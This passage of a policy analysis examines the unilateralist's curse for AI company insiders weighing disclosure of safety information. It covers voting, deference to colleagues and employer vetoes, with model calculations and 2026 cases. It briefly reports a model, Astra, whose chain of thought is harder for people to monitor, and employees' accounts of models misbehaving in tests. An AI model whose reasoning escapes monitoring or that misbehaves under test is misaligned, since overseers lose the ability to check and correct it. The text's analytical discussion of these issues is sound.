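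The report may have revealed the safety fact only a few days before people would have learned it anyway. OpenAI's system card for Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor its chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. The general idea behind the technical fact was already public. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025) lists a shift away from readable reasoning as one of four threats to monitoring, and Kahn mentions earlier studies that found such designs could save computing power. Rivals learned mainly that OpenAI had thought the approach worth using.

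Some existing arrangements are meant to separate the two kinds of fact. In 2025, about forty researchers, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate how well people can monitor their models and to publish the results, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model's evaluations and safeguards. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff wide access to its systems but excluded "model architectures", which it said had a high risk of leaking.

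But the separation has a drawback, because part of the technical fact was also useful for oversight. Pachocki argued that monitoring could become harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. If he is right, a rule against certain designs wouldn't solve the problem, though it might help a good deal if the design is the main cause. Outsiders can't weigh these possibilities unless they know that the design changed.

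A partial disclosure can also mislead. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* describes Astra as alarmingly hard to monitor, but notes that the leak briefly made the situation look even worse than it was. Pachocki later explained more in public, which could correct a misreading, but rivals would still know what OpenAI had done.

The curse therefore applies to the technical fact much as it does to the training method, because one source was enough and the source's identity made no difference to a rival. But it applies only weakly to the safety fact, because the company's own documents soon confirmed the main point and it contained little that anyone could misuse. Nobody has publicly identified the source, so the motive is also unknown. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed deny being the source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals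 in open letter*. Without evidence that a rival copied the design because of the story, or that a regulator acted on it, even the sign of V* is uncertain.

### "It would come out anyway"

An insider who wants to disclose information may argue that it will become public anyway. This can mean that attackers would discover it on their own or that someone else would publish it.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing a method gives attackers little if they would soon discover it themselves. But they warn against looking only at the most capable attackers. A state may employ researchers who could reproduce a result, while many less capable groups could use it only if someone else published it. Defenders may also be about to make the same discovery, which would reduce the benefit of disclosure.

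They reject the argument that someone else will publish anyway. In their view, researchers should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", because otherwise each can excuse publishing by pointing to the others. A 2019 dispute over OpenAI's text-generating model GPT-2 shows the difficulty. OpenAI had delayed the model's full release because of concerns about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published a version of it, partly to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. Their work provided real evidence of how hard GPT-2 was to copy, but publishing their version also helped make their prediction come true.

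The chance that someone else will release the same information doesn't excuse a harmful disclosure. Suppose an insider thinks that disclosure would do 10 units of harm, and that there is an 80% chance of someone else releasing the information at about the same time. The insider's own disclosure would still add 2 units of expected harm. The same chance would also reduce the expected benefit of a good disclosure by 80%. And if the other people who might release the information are colleagues reasoning in the same way, each of them is relying on a release that might never happen if they all held back.

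Timing is the exception. If the information will come out in a year anyway, disclosing it today gives everyone a year's head start, and V* should measure the effect of that year. The head start might help defenders more than attackers, or the reverse. According to thezvi's *AI #191*, a leak in October 2026 revealed a critical flaw in PHP, software that runs many websites, one day before a fix was due. The flaw was going to become public anyway, but the leak left website owners exposed for a day with no fix to install.

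### The value of waiting

An insider can usually disclose later but can't take a disclosure back, which is a reason to wait if they expect to learn something that could change the decision. Waiting could be worse than disclosing now if the harm they want to prevent would happen before they learn it.

The following numbers are made up for illustration and come from no source. An insider thinks there is a 60% chance that a disclosure would do 10 units of good and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. Disclosing now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 units on average. The insider could instead wait a month to see whether the affected companies have a fix. Waiting reduces the good that the disclosure could do but not the harm. The table gives the average value of waiting and then choosing the better option, with silence worth zero:

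| What the insider learns in the month | Delay costs 2 units of the benefit | Delay costs 8 units of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| For certain whether disclosure does good | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| A clue that is right three times in four | 2.6 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0 |

If delay reduces the benefit of disclosure by 2 units, waiting is better than disclosing immediately even when the insider expects only an imperfect clue, because it helps the insider avoid harmful disclosures. An insider who will learn for certain whether disclosure would do harm, for instance, stays silent in the 40% of cases where it would and gains 8 units in the other 60%, for an expected gain of 4.8 units. If the insider will learn nothing, waiting only wastes time. If delay reduces the benefit by 8 units, immediate disclosure is best in every row.

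Other insiders may speak during the month, which makes waiting less valuable. If there is an even chance that someone else does, and their disclosure is also worth about 2 units on average, the value of waiting to know for certain falls from 4.8 to about 3.4, which is still more than 2. The calculation assumes the insider will still be able to disclose at the end of the month. Someone who expects to lose access to the evidence has less reason to wait, although keeping a record may be enough to preserve the choice.

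The case for waiting is strongest for the training method, because its release is permanent and a few months might show whether defenders can prepare. For the misreported test, a day or two to check the log may be well worth it, but a month could be too long if hospitals or banks are about to install the model because of the false figure. Delay helps least with an opinion, since its author can revise it later and others can answer it.

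People can also misjudge urgency. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He suspected, correctly, that other scientists were close to the same discovery, but at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, but he could not take back the idea he had shared.

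When several insiders are waiting, the one who most overestimates the danger of delay is likely to speak first. The curse can therefore affect when insiders disclose as well as whether they do. A deadline that everyone can check, such as a model's planned release date, leaves less room for this mistake than a general feeling that time is running out.

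## Deferring to colleagues

Few insiders could work out alone how far to raise their threshold, but they can also draw on other people's judgment. Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity covers both approaches. Under this principle, anyone who acts "out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the change "ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". Ex ante means before anyone knows how the case will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, once everyone in such situations follows it, the curse no longer produces too many actions or too few.

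An insider can follow the principle and still act alone. Four insiders who each adopt a threshold of 1 are following it, and each will still disclose when the case looks strong enough. The principle also applies to blocking disclosure. If four of the five employees favoured telling a regulator and the fifth could stop them by warning management, the fifth should become less willing to do that.

Bostrom and colleagues allow several methods. People can adjust their estimates privately, talk the matter over, hold a vote and obey it, or imagine a vote and act as the majority would want.

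### Talking it over

The five employees who know about the failed safety test could start by comparing what they know. One of them may have tested whether the method works on models that people have already downloaded, which matters a great deal to the value of disclosure. They could also compare their estimates of that value. In the model, the best combined estimate is the average, as Bostrom and colleagues note in the working paper. If the five estimates are −1.8, −1.2, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.4, the average is −0.82, and the fifth employee can see that the other four all think disclosure would do harm. It would help if everyone wrote down a number before the conversation, because people who adjust to the first speaker also copy that speaker's mistake.

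Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge limits to sharing evidence. It takes time, the people involved may not be able to identify one another, and when the question is whether to release information, sharing it may be the act in dispute. The five can discuss the method among themselves without disclosing anything, since they all have access to it already, but describing it to a sixth engineer whom the company hasn't cleared would be a disclosure. An insider could ask in general terms ("if a test found an easy way past a model's refusals, would you want the public to know?"), although a colleague who knows what the insider works on might guess the specifics.

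An employee who starts such a discussion also takes a risk. Once the fifth employee has mentioned calling a reporter, any of the other four could tell a manager. If the story then appears in the press, the fifth employee will be the first suspect, even if someone else was the source. The rules on such conversations may also be unclear. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In their open letter, which thezvi quotes, the researchers urged the company to set out how staff may work with such organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns. Employees who are unsure of the rules have a reason to consult fewer people.

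The five may still disagree after a full and frank discussion. The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people must arrive at the same probabilities if they start from the same assumptions and each knows the others' current probabilities, knows that the others know theirs, and so on. This is because each person's opinion is evidence that the others have to take into account.

Real colleagues rarely meet the conditions. The fifth employee may have started out believing that public pressure usually makes companies fix things, while the others doubted it. Bostrom and colleagues regard the assumption of shared starting points as problematic, and add that getting everyone's honest estimate into the open can be as hard as sharing the evidence. Philosophers also dispute how far someone should move towards the view of an equally careful and informed person who disagrees. The five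 employees don't have to resolve that dispute, because they can agree on a course of action even if their beliefs still differ.

### Holding a vote and obeying it

Bostrom and colleagues summarize this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". The fifth employee can still believe that disclosure would do good and keep arguing for it with the other four, but doesn't call the reporter while the majority opposes it.

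Deferring asks a lot of a conscientious person. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people with different moral theories could accept a rule of deferring to the group. Someone who thinks right actions are those permitted by the most beneficial set of rules might include it in that set, and others might treat it as a guide to serving the common good. In the working paper, they compare the rule to the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legal authority, on which a person should accept an authority if doing so makes them more likely to act on the reasons that already apply to them. By that test, the fifth employee should defer only if the group judges better than that employee would alone.

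Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in a unilateralist situation should press for a majority vote among those able to act, obey the result and encourage others to do the same. A much cruder rule, that only the tallest person may decide, would also lift the curse if everyone agreed to it, because the number of people in the group would no longer matter. But the group would have no protection from the tallest person's mistakes, and hardly anyone would accept the arrangement.

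Bostrom and colleagues found that for a group of five, majority voting comes close to the best possible payoff, the one people would get if they knew the true value of every action. The figures in the table compare the two and were calculated for this report. They use the same assumptions as the paper's thresholds, including independent errors and an equal chance that a disclosure is good or bad. Staying silent has a payoff of zero.

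| How the five decide | Average value per possible disclosure | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| They know the true value | 0.40 | 100% |
| They average their estimates | 0.36 | 91% |
| They hold a majority vote | 0.35 | 88% |
| Each uses the best threshold alone | 0.33 | 83% |
| The tallest decides | 0.28 | 71% |
| Each discloses on any estimate above zero | 0.21 | 53% |

Five careful people do worse when each is free to act alone than when they let the tallest of them decide for the group. A vote does nearly as well as averaging their estimates, even though it ignores the size of each estimate. If four employees put the value of disclosure at −0.1 and the fifth puts it at +2, the average is positive but the vote is four to one against. The vote is safer if the fifth employee has made a large error, but the average is better if the fifth employee knows something the others don't.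 All five had the same facts about the failed test, which favours the vote.

The vote works this well only if people vote honestly and obey the result, whether or not it favours disclosure. If three of the five favour disclosure, the other two must not warn the company in time to prevent it. A vote also carries all the risks of a discussion, and it shows each participant exactly what position the others take.

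Colleagues who are nervous about disclosure may prefer to require unanimity, which gives each of them a veto. All five would favour a helpful disclosure with V* = +1 only 42% of the time, so the group would wrongly stay silent 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse with the sign reversed. They illustrate it with the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused.

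Researchers have sometimes shown this kind of collective restraint. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues cite it as an example of a group creating a new procedure to decide by consensus rather than by voting. The microbiologists could talk openly about the kind of work they were stopping, but five employees can't call a conference about a method that most attendees aren't allowed to know.

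### Imagining the vote

An insider who can't safely raise the subject with colleagues can still predict how a vote would go, and disclose only if a majority would be in favour. If the fifth employee correctly predicts that the other four would oppose disclosure, the information stays inside the company and nobody is exposed by raising the subject.

An insider who knows nothing about the others' opinions can only predict the others' votes from their own estimate. An insider who started with no view and arrived at an estimate of +0.5 should expect each colleague to be slightly more likely than not to agree (about 58% in the model), because they are all judging the same thing. The imagined vote therefore matches the insider's own opinion. If all five insiders did this, each would again disclose on any estimate above zero.

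Bostrom and colleagues also note that people may overestimate how far others share their views. They think the rule would still reduce the curse somewhat, provided that the most optimistic people realise they are more optimistic than most. So an insider imagining the vote needs evidence about colleagues beyond their own estimate, such as a remark in a meeting or the outcome of an earlier dispute over a release. An insider who is usually more alarmed than everyone else has good reason to expect to lose the vote.

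### Who should vote

Under the proposal, only the people who could carry out the action would vote. Bostrom and colleagues defend this limit mainly on the grounds that these people are often easy to identify. They may not be easy to identify at an AI company, and the paper also gives several reasons to include more people.

A vote among only the colleagues who have access to the information may be a poor guide. Someone who understands the risks may have a better opinion than someone who merely has access to the file. Such a vote may also be unfair to those affected. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could take some action, two of whom favour it, while nearly all of the millions who would bear the consequences think it would do harm. A two-to-one vote seems a poor reason to go ahead. The group with access may also be unrepresentative, because people who disapproved of a line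 of work may have chosen never to acquire the means to do it. An engineer who turned down a job on the company's cyber-testing team would have no vote on the failed test, and it is hard to know which way that engineer's vote would have changed the result.

Ellsberg's leak is the paper's hardest case, since people with clearance would probably have voted against it if asked. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that many outsiders would have voted for it. In the working paper they connect this to power, noting that a norm of conformity helps any group that adopts it to hold together, including groups that society would prefer to see fall apart, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. An AI company is very different from a cartel, but if its staff agree to defer to one another, secrets of every kind will be easier to keep, including those that the public ought to know.

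There are also reasons to exclude some colleagues from the vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations voting on a plan to alter the climate, where one nation intends to proceed whatever the result. The other four give up some of their freedom to decide, and it seems unfair to let the fifth influence them without giving up any of its own. The same reasoning would exclude an employee who has already arranged to meet a reporter, and a colleague who wouldn't accept disclosure whatever the count, since that person isn't giving up anything either.

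Including outsiders in the vote raises a further problem, because they can't judge a secret they don't know, and telling them would make the vote pointless. For imagined votes, the working paper's solution is for the insider to suppose that outsiders knew the information, and to ask whether they would then want it released in the real world, where few people know it.

Including outsiders in the imagined vote doesn't always favour disclosure. People who understood the method in the failed test, and saw that criminals could use it against their own bank or hospital, might well side with the four cautious employees. People who had bought the model believing that it refused 98% of dangerous requests would probably want to know that the true figure was 80%. Both judgements depend on the outsiders being informed. After Mills's report on unreleased models, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote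 that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Casar speaks for people who would be affected, but he can't know what the employees would reveal.

Polling the whole staff would spread the information further, and most of the people added would have the same employer and no special knowledge of the test. Outside experts would have relevant knowledge and wouldn't be on the company's payroll, but telling them the details is itself a disclosure unless the company agrees to it.

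Bostrom and colleagues don't settle who should vote. This is a gap in the principle because an insider who can choose the electorate can usually find one that agrees with them. The insider can partly guard against this by choosing the electorate before guessing how it would vote, and by checking whether they would accept the same electorate in a case where it would probably say no.

### Why colleagues are not independent judges

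Majority voting does well in the model because each person's errors are independent. Colleagues' errors are correlated, since they often learned the same methods and may have heard the same executive explain why a finding isn't serious. If half the variance of each person's error is shared, as in the earlier example, the average view of five colleagues is only as accurate as that of about 1.7 independent judges. For a hundred colleagues, the equivalent is just under two. These figures are again this report's own calculations.

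Bostrom and colleagues cite research showing that majority voting can still work with some correlation between voters, and that voters need to be better than chance only on average. So a vote among colleagues can still improve on one person's opinion, but when their judgments are correlated, a lopsided result is much weaker evidence than it appears.

A bias that colleagues share is a more serious problem than random error that they share. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias if people's biases are at least partly independent, but company stock gives employees the same bias. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in early trading on the day Mills's report appeared. Nothing shows that the report caused the fall, but an employee who owns shares can see what a damaging disclosure might cost. They may sincerely believe that the disclosure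 is too dangerous without being able to tell how much the shares contributed to that belief.

Suppose owning company stock and feeling loyal to the company lead all five employees to undervalue every disclosure by one unit. A helpful disclosure with V* = +1 would then win a majority only 50% of the time, compared with 97% without this bias. If each employee acted alone, at least one would disclose it 97% of the time, and the chance of a harmful disclosure at V* = −1 would be only about 11%. With this much shared bias, deferring to the majority does more damage than the curse.

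Armstrong gives an example of the opposite lean. When critics challenged scientists who were making flu viruses more dangerous to study them, the scientists relied on internal reviews, reviewers whose priorities were close to their own, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. He thinks these tools suited ordinary research problems but weren't designed for small chances of disaster. He adds that there is little data on such risks, so people's conclusions depend heavily on the models they use and vary widely, which makes the curse stronger. An insider worried about an unlikely catastrophe therefore needs other people's judgment more than usual, but has less reason to think that their closest colleagues can supply it.

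An insider can allow for this by looking at who holds each opinion. A colleague with no shares, or one trained in a different field, adds more than another member of the same team. Support for a disclosure from someone who would lose money from it deserves more weight than opposition from someone who would also lose money.

### What silence shows

An insider's only evidence of colleagues' opinions is often that none of them has disclosed anything. The strength of this evidence depends on what they would have done if they had favoured disclosure.

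The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose that the fifth employee and the four colleagues each judge correctly 84% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that disclosure was beforehand as likely to be right as wrong. The fifth employee favours disclosure and so begins 84% confident that it is right. If everyone who favours disclosure acts on it, a colleague stays silent 16% of the time when disclosure is right and 84% of the time when it is wrong. Each silence multiplies the odds that disclosure is right by 0.16 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.19, so four silences multiply them by about 0.0013.

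If fear keeps nine in ten supporters of disclosure from acting, a colleague would stay silent 91.6% of the time when disclosure is right and 98.4% of the time when it is wrong. Silence from four colleagues would then multiply the fifth employee's odds that disclosure is right by only about 0.75.

| Colleagues who would act if they favoured disclosure | Four silences multiply the odds by | Fifth employee's confidence afterwards |
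|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0013 | 0.7% |
| Half | 0.16 | 45% |
| One in ten | 0.75 | 80% |
| None | 1 | 84% |

Colleagues' silence can therefore be nearly conclusive evidence or almost worthless, depending on how many of them would dare to speak. An insider has to estimate that number before drawing conclusions from the silence, and the evidence that fear keeps AI company staff quiet suggests that many would not.

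Shared errors also weaken the inference. If the four colleagues always think alike, their silence counts as one opinion, and even without fear the fifth employee's confidence falls only to 50%. Caution has a similar effect. Suppose the true value is either +1 or −1 and all four have raised their thresholds for disclosing to 1. Their silence then multiplies the odds that disclosure is good by about 0.07 instead of 0.0013, because cautious people stay silent about many disclosures that they think would do some good. Insiders therefore learn less from each other's silence when more of them follow the principle of conformity.

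A colleague who seems silent may have reported the failed test to a regulator in confidence, may still be deciding, or may be waiting for someone else to go first. Asking colleagues directly, if it is safe, gives much better evidence than watching them. If it isn't safe, an arrangement that holds reports until a second person comes forward could reveal hidden agreement.

### What insiders have said in public

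An insider trying to guess colleagues' views has two large pieces of public evidence from 2026. The first is *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition that Wang signed. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would let the world deliberately slow automated AI development if it had to. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, despite headlines about one.

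akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on the day of its launch, 28 July, under the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Wang later counted 1,386.

Her guess that they made up 8–10% of frontier staff may be too high. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask based on LinkedIn headcounts. It put the share at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google, including DeepMind, or about 4% overall. Even 1,386 names would be only about 5% of the same headcount. But the figures depend on who counts as frontier staff, and LinkedIn totals include many people who don't work on building models.

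The percentage is also a poor measure of dissent, because signing didn't mean defying the employer. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements in support. Anthropic's chief executive also signed. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Their reasons may have varied, but a public list of names evidently misses some people who are willing to be counted.

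The letter's signers didn't all agree with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned response was better than a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. This helps anyone imagining a vote among colleagues, since an employee who had thought they were alone in worrying about the pace of AI now knows otherwise.

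But the fifth employee can't infer from the letter how colleagues would vote on the failed test. A signatory may want governments to be able to slow AI development and still think it reckless to publish a way past a model's refusals. Colleagues who didn't sign because they distrust government may favour telling customers about a false safety figure. An insider can still use the signatories' names to get some idea of whom to approach within the same company.

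The second piece of evidence is Mills's report in Axios on 24 November 2026, which drew on more than two dozen sources. It is more relevant to the question because it concerns unreleased models and confidential tests. According to the sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could release their most powerful internal models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

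These accounts are good evidence of serious concern inside both companies, but not of how common it is. By the LinkedIn count, the two companies had about 16,000 employees in July, so two dozen people would be fewer than two in every thousand. Some of the sources also worked elsewhere. And all of them were willing to talk to a reporter, which makes them more likely than their colleagues to favour disclosure.

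The content of the sources' disclosures may be more informative than the number of sources. In the published article, they described how the models had misbehaved in tests but gave no instructions that would help anyone misuse the models. An insider could reasonably infer from this that some colleagues accept general warnings to the press, but not how many of them would also accept the release of a working method or would prefer to send it to a regulator.

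## When the employer decides what is too dangerous to disclose

An insider who can't rely on colleagues could follow an existing rule instead. Bostrom and colleagues offer this as one way to satisfy the principle of conformity. In a unilateralist situation, people should "defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs", provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did so. Some laws, for example, leave a decision to a democratic vote or an official with special authority. Bostrom and colleagues also mention an informal arrangement among scientific journals. After two studies published in the early 2000s raised fears that they could help people develop biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice before publishing them.

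An employee's nearest institution is the company's own procedure, such as a confidentiality policy or executive approval of publications. Bostrom and colleagues don't discuss employers, so extending their rule to company policy is an inference.

### The case for letting the company decide

Letting one person decide removes the curse even if the group chooses that person arbitrarily, such as by picking the tallest. Suppose the five employees who know about the failed safety test leave the decision to one executive, who judges no better than they do. The chance that a harmful disclosure with V* = −1 happens falls from 57.8% to 15.9%, but the chance that a helpful one with V* = +1 happens also falls, from almost 100% to 84%. Staff are also more likely to accept the executive than the tallest employee as the decider, because they agreed to follow company policy when they took the job.

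The company may also know things that its employees don't. For example, it might have promised another developer to stay silent about a weakness they share until that developer has fixed it. An employee who doesn't know about the promise can't consider it when deciding whether to disclose.

Most staff may be equally unaware of security threats. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. A security team that knows of such attempts has reason to worry about a technical conversation on a private phone, even if the conversation seems harmless to the researcher having it.

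Even people who campaign for disclosure think the company should have the first chance to act. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked companies not to punish employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". On that view, an insider should normally try the company's procedure first but doesn't have to accept its answer as final.

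Deferring to employers can also leave a smaller version of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the country with the most favourable view of an action will probably be the one that allows it. AI companies could have the same problem. If three of them independently discover a dangerous training method with V* = −1, and each decides for itself, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40%, compared with over 99% if thirty engineers each decided alone.

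### How much bias deference can tolerate

The tallest person's decision is a fair substitute for the group's only if that person has no bias for or against acting. Bostrom and colleagues state this condition and concede that institutions may not always meet it, but they don't calculate how much bias would make deference a mistake.

The figures below extend the model to answer that question and show the average value per possible disclosure. They assume, as before, that good and bad disclosures are equally common. A company with a bias of one unit undervalues every disclosure by one unit, the typical size of a careful insider's error. In the second row, the company knows more than its employees, so its random errors are half as large as theirs. Never disclosing anything has a value of zero, and deciding with perfect knowledge would have a value of 0.40.

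| Who decides | No bias | Bias of 1 unit | Bias of 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that judges as well as one employee | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Company with errors half as large | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Five employees who ignore the curse and disclose whenever their own estimate is above zero achieve 0.21. A company that undervalues every disclosure by about one unit does roughly as well, and a company with a larger bias does worse. If the five employees each use the best threshold, they achieve 0.33, which is better than any of the biased companies in the table.

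Better information improves the decisions of a company with little or no bias, but makes those of a heavily biased company slightly worse. With a bias of two units against disclosure, a company approves a helpful disclosure with V* = +1 only when a random error pushes its estimate up by more than one unit. That happens 16% of the time if its errors are as large as an employee's, but only 2% of the time if they are half as large. So an employee can't settle the matter by observing that executives know more, because their extra knowledge only helps if they use it to judge the disclosure's true value.

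Nobody has measured this bias at a real AI company, and it probably varies between disclosures, depending on whom the information would hurt.

### Harm to the public and harm to the company

Bostrom's typology of information hazards includes data hazards and idea hazards, which can threaten anyone. It also includes intellectual property hazards (lost trade secrets) and embarrassment hazards (damaged reputations), which mainly harm whoever holds the information. An executive who calls a document an information hazard may mean any of these.

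Suppose an insider asks permission to send three documents to a regulator. The first contains the exact requests from the failed safety test, the second describes the training method that the thirty engineers know, and the third is the log of the misreported test. The company might call all three too dangerous to send.

Leaking the requests would embarrass the company and help criminals, so the company's interests largely match the public's. A biased company would probably still make the right decision about publishing them, though it might be too reluctant to tell a regulator in confidence. The training method is both dangerous and a trade secret, so the company would want to keep it private even if it posed no threat to anyone else. The company's and the public's interests conflict over the log, because if the insider removes the requests that succeeded, almost all the remaining harm from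 disclosure would fall on the company and people who profited from the false figure.

The insider can ask the employer who outside the company would be hurt by disclosure, and how. A specific answer, such as "the same requests work on a model that hospitals use", deserves more weight than a general reference to safety. But a vague answer doesn't prove bad faith, because a full explanation might reveal the secret.

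An employee can also ask whether the company would have objected to disclosing the same kind of information if it had been flattering. In the case of the misreported test, the company published a refusal rate of 98%, so it can't easily argue that refusal rates are too dangerous to publish when the true rate turns out to be 80%.

### When every office can say no

A safety paper might need approval from a company's research, security, legal, policy and communications offices, any of which could stop it. The curse then works in reverse, as it does when colleagues must be unanimous. The most pessimistic office determines the result, and it probably underestimates the value of publishing.

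The next table uses the same assumptions about error as the five-employee example. The offices are unbiased, and their errors are independent.

| Offices that must all agree | Chance a helpful disclosure (V* = +1) gets out | Chance a harmful disclosure (V* = −1) gets out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 42% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | almost zero |

Adding a second office lowers the chances of a harmful disclosure and a helpful one by about 13 percentage points each. Going from two offices to five lowers the chance of a harmful disclosure by only another 2.5 points, but lowers the chance of a helpful one by another 29.

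Economists studied this trade-off long before anyone named the unilateralist's curse. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising decisions when everyone makes mistakes. In a polyarchy, several people or firms can each approve a project independently. In a hierarchy, a project must pass one level before it reaches the next. They likened a polyarchy to electrical relays wired in parallel and a hierarchy to relays wired in series.

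The 1985 version by Sah and Stiglitz sets out the simplest case, with two reviewers. If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and a hierarchy with probability p². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless the reviewers are certain to accept or certain to reject. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, however people define good and bad.

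Sah and Stiglitz found that a polyarchy does better relative to a hierarchy as good projects become more common or more valuable compared with bad ones. When their formulas are applied to disclosures with V* of +1 or −1, the two systems tie if good and bad disclosures are equally common. If four in five of the disclosures that insiders consider are good, letting either of two people approve is better. If the harmful disclosures would do ten times as much damage as the helpful ones would do good, requiring both to approve is better. A company that mostly handles dangerous technical details can defend a strict procedure on these grounds, but it would struggle to defend using that procedure for reports of misconduct.

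A group can also require some number of approvals between one and all. Sah and Stiglitz's follow-up paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), treated the level of agreement a committee requires as something to optimise. With five reviewers, a simple majority rule would let through 97% of helpful disclosures, compared with 42% if each reviewer had a veto, with little loss of safety.

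Offices that keep their vetoes could correct for the curse, as insiders can. By symmetry with the insiders' threshold of 1, each of four offices should block a disclosure only if it estimates the value to be below −1. The chance that at least one office blocks a helpful disclosure with V* = +1 then falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. In practice, offices may have an incentive to block more readily instead, because executives can trace a damaging publication to the person who approved it but rarely learn what good a blocked paper would have done.

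Bostrom and colleagues illustrate vetoes with the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution. They accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, but think others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good. Members often cite the common good in both cases. In 2011, the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. An outsider can't easily tell whether such an argument was the real reason, and employees have the same difficulty when a company cites public safety.

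Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applied this point to censorship. A review board member who can block a post that the other members would allow acts unilaterally, just as a writer does by publishing something that others consider harmful. Davis had seen people use the curse to justify censorship and suspected that some of them were really protecting an interest group's power. He admitted that if nobody else shared the suspicion, he might just be unusually paranoid.

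One reader replied to Davis's post that reviewers could avoid the problem by voting. Davis distinguished random errors, which people can correct by listening to their peers, from a bias that the whole community shares, which he called a different and harder problem. A company that replaced five vetoes with a majority vote would reduce the effect of one office's excessive caution. But the vote would not correct a bias that all five offices shared, such as a desire to protect the same product launch.

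### The dismissals at OpenAI

A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a company's judgment about its own secrets. On 1 October, the company dismissed safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

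People at OpenAI had disagreed about how much METR should see. Hindustan Times reported that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

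Meanwhile, Balesni was urging AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people couldn't read. Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt his own version, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

Within weeks of The Information's story about Astra on 1 September, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings at the same hour and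 fired them.

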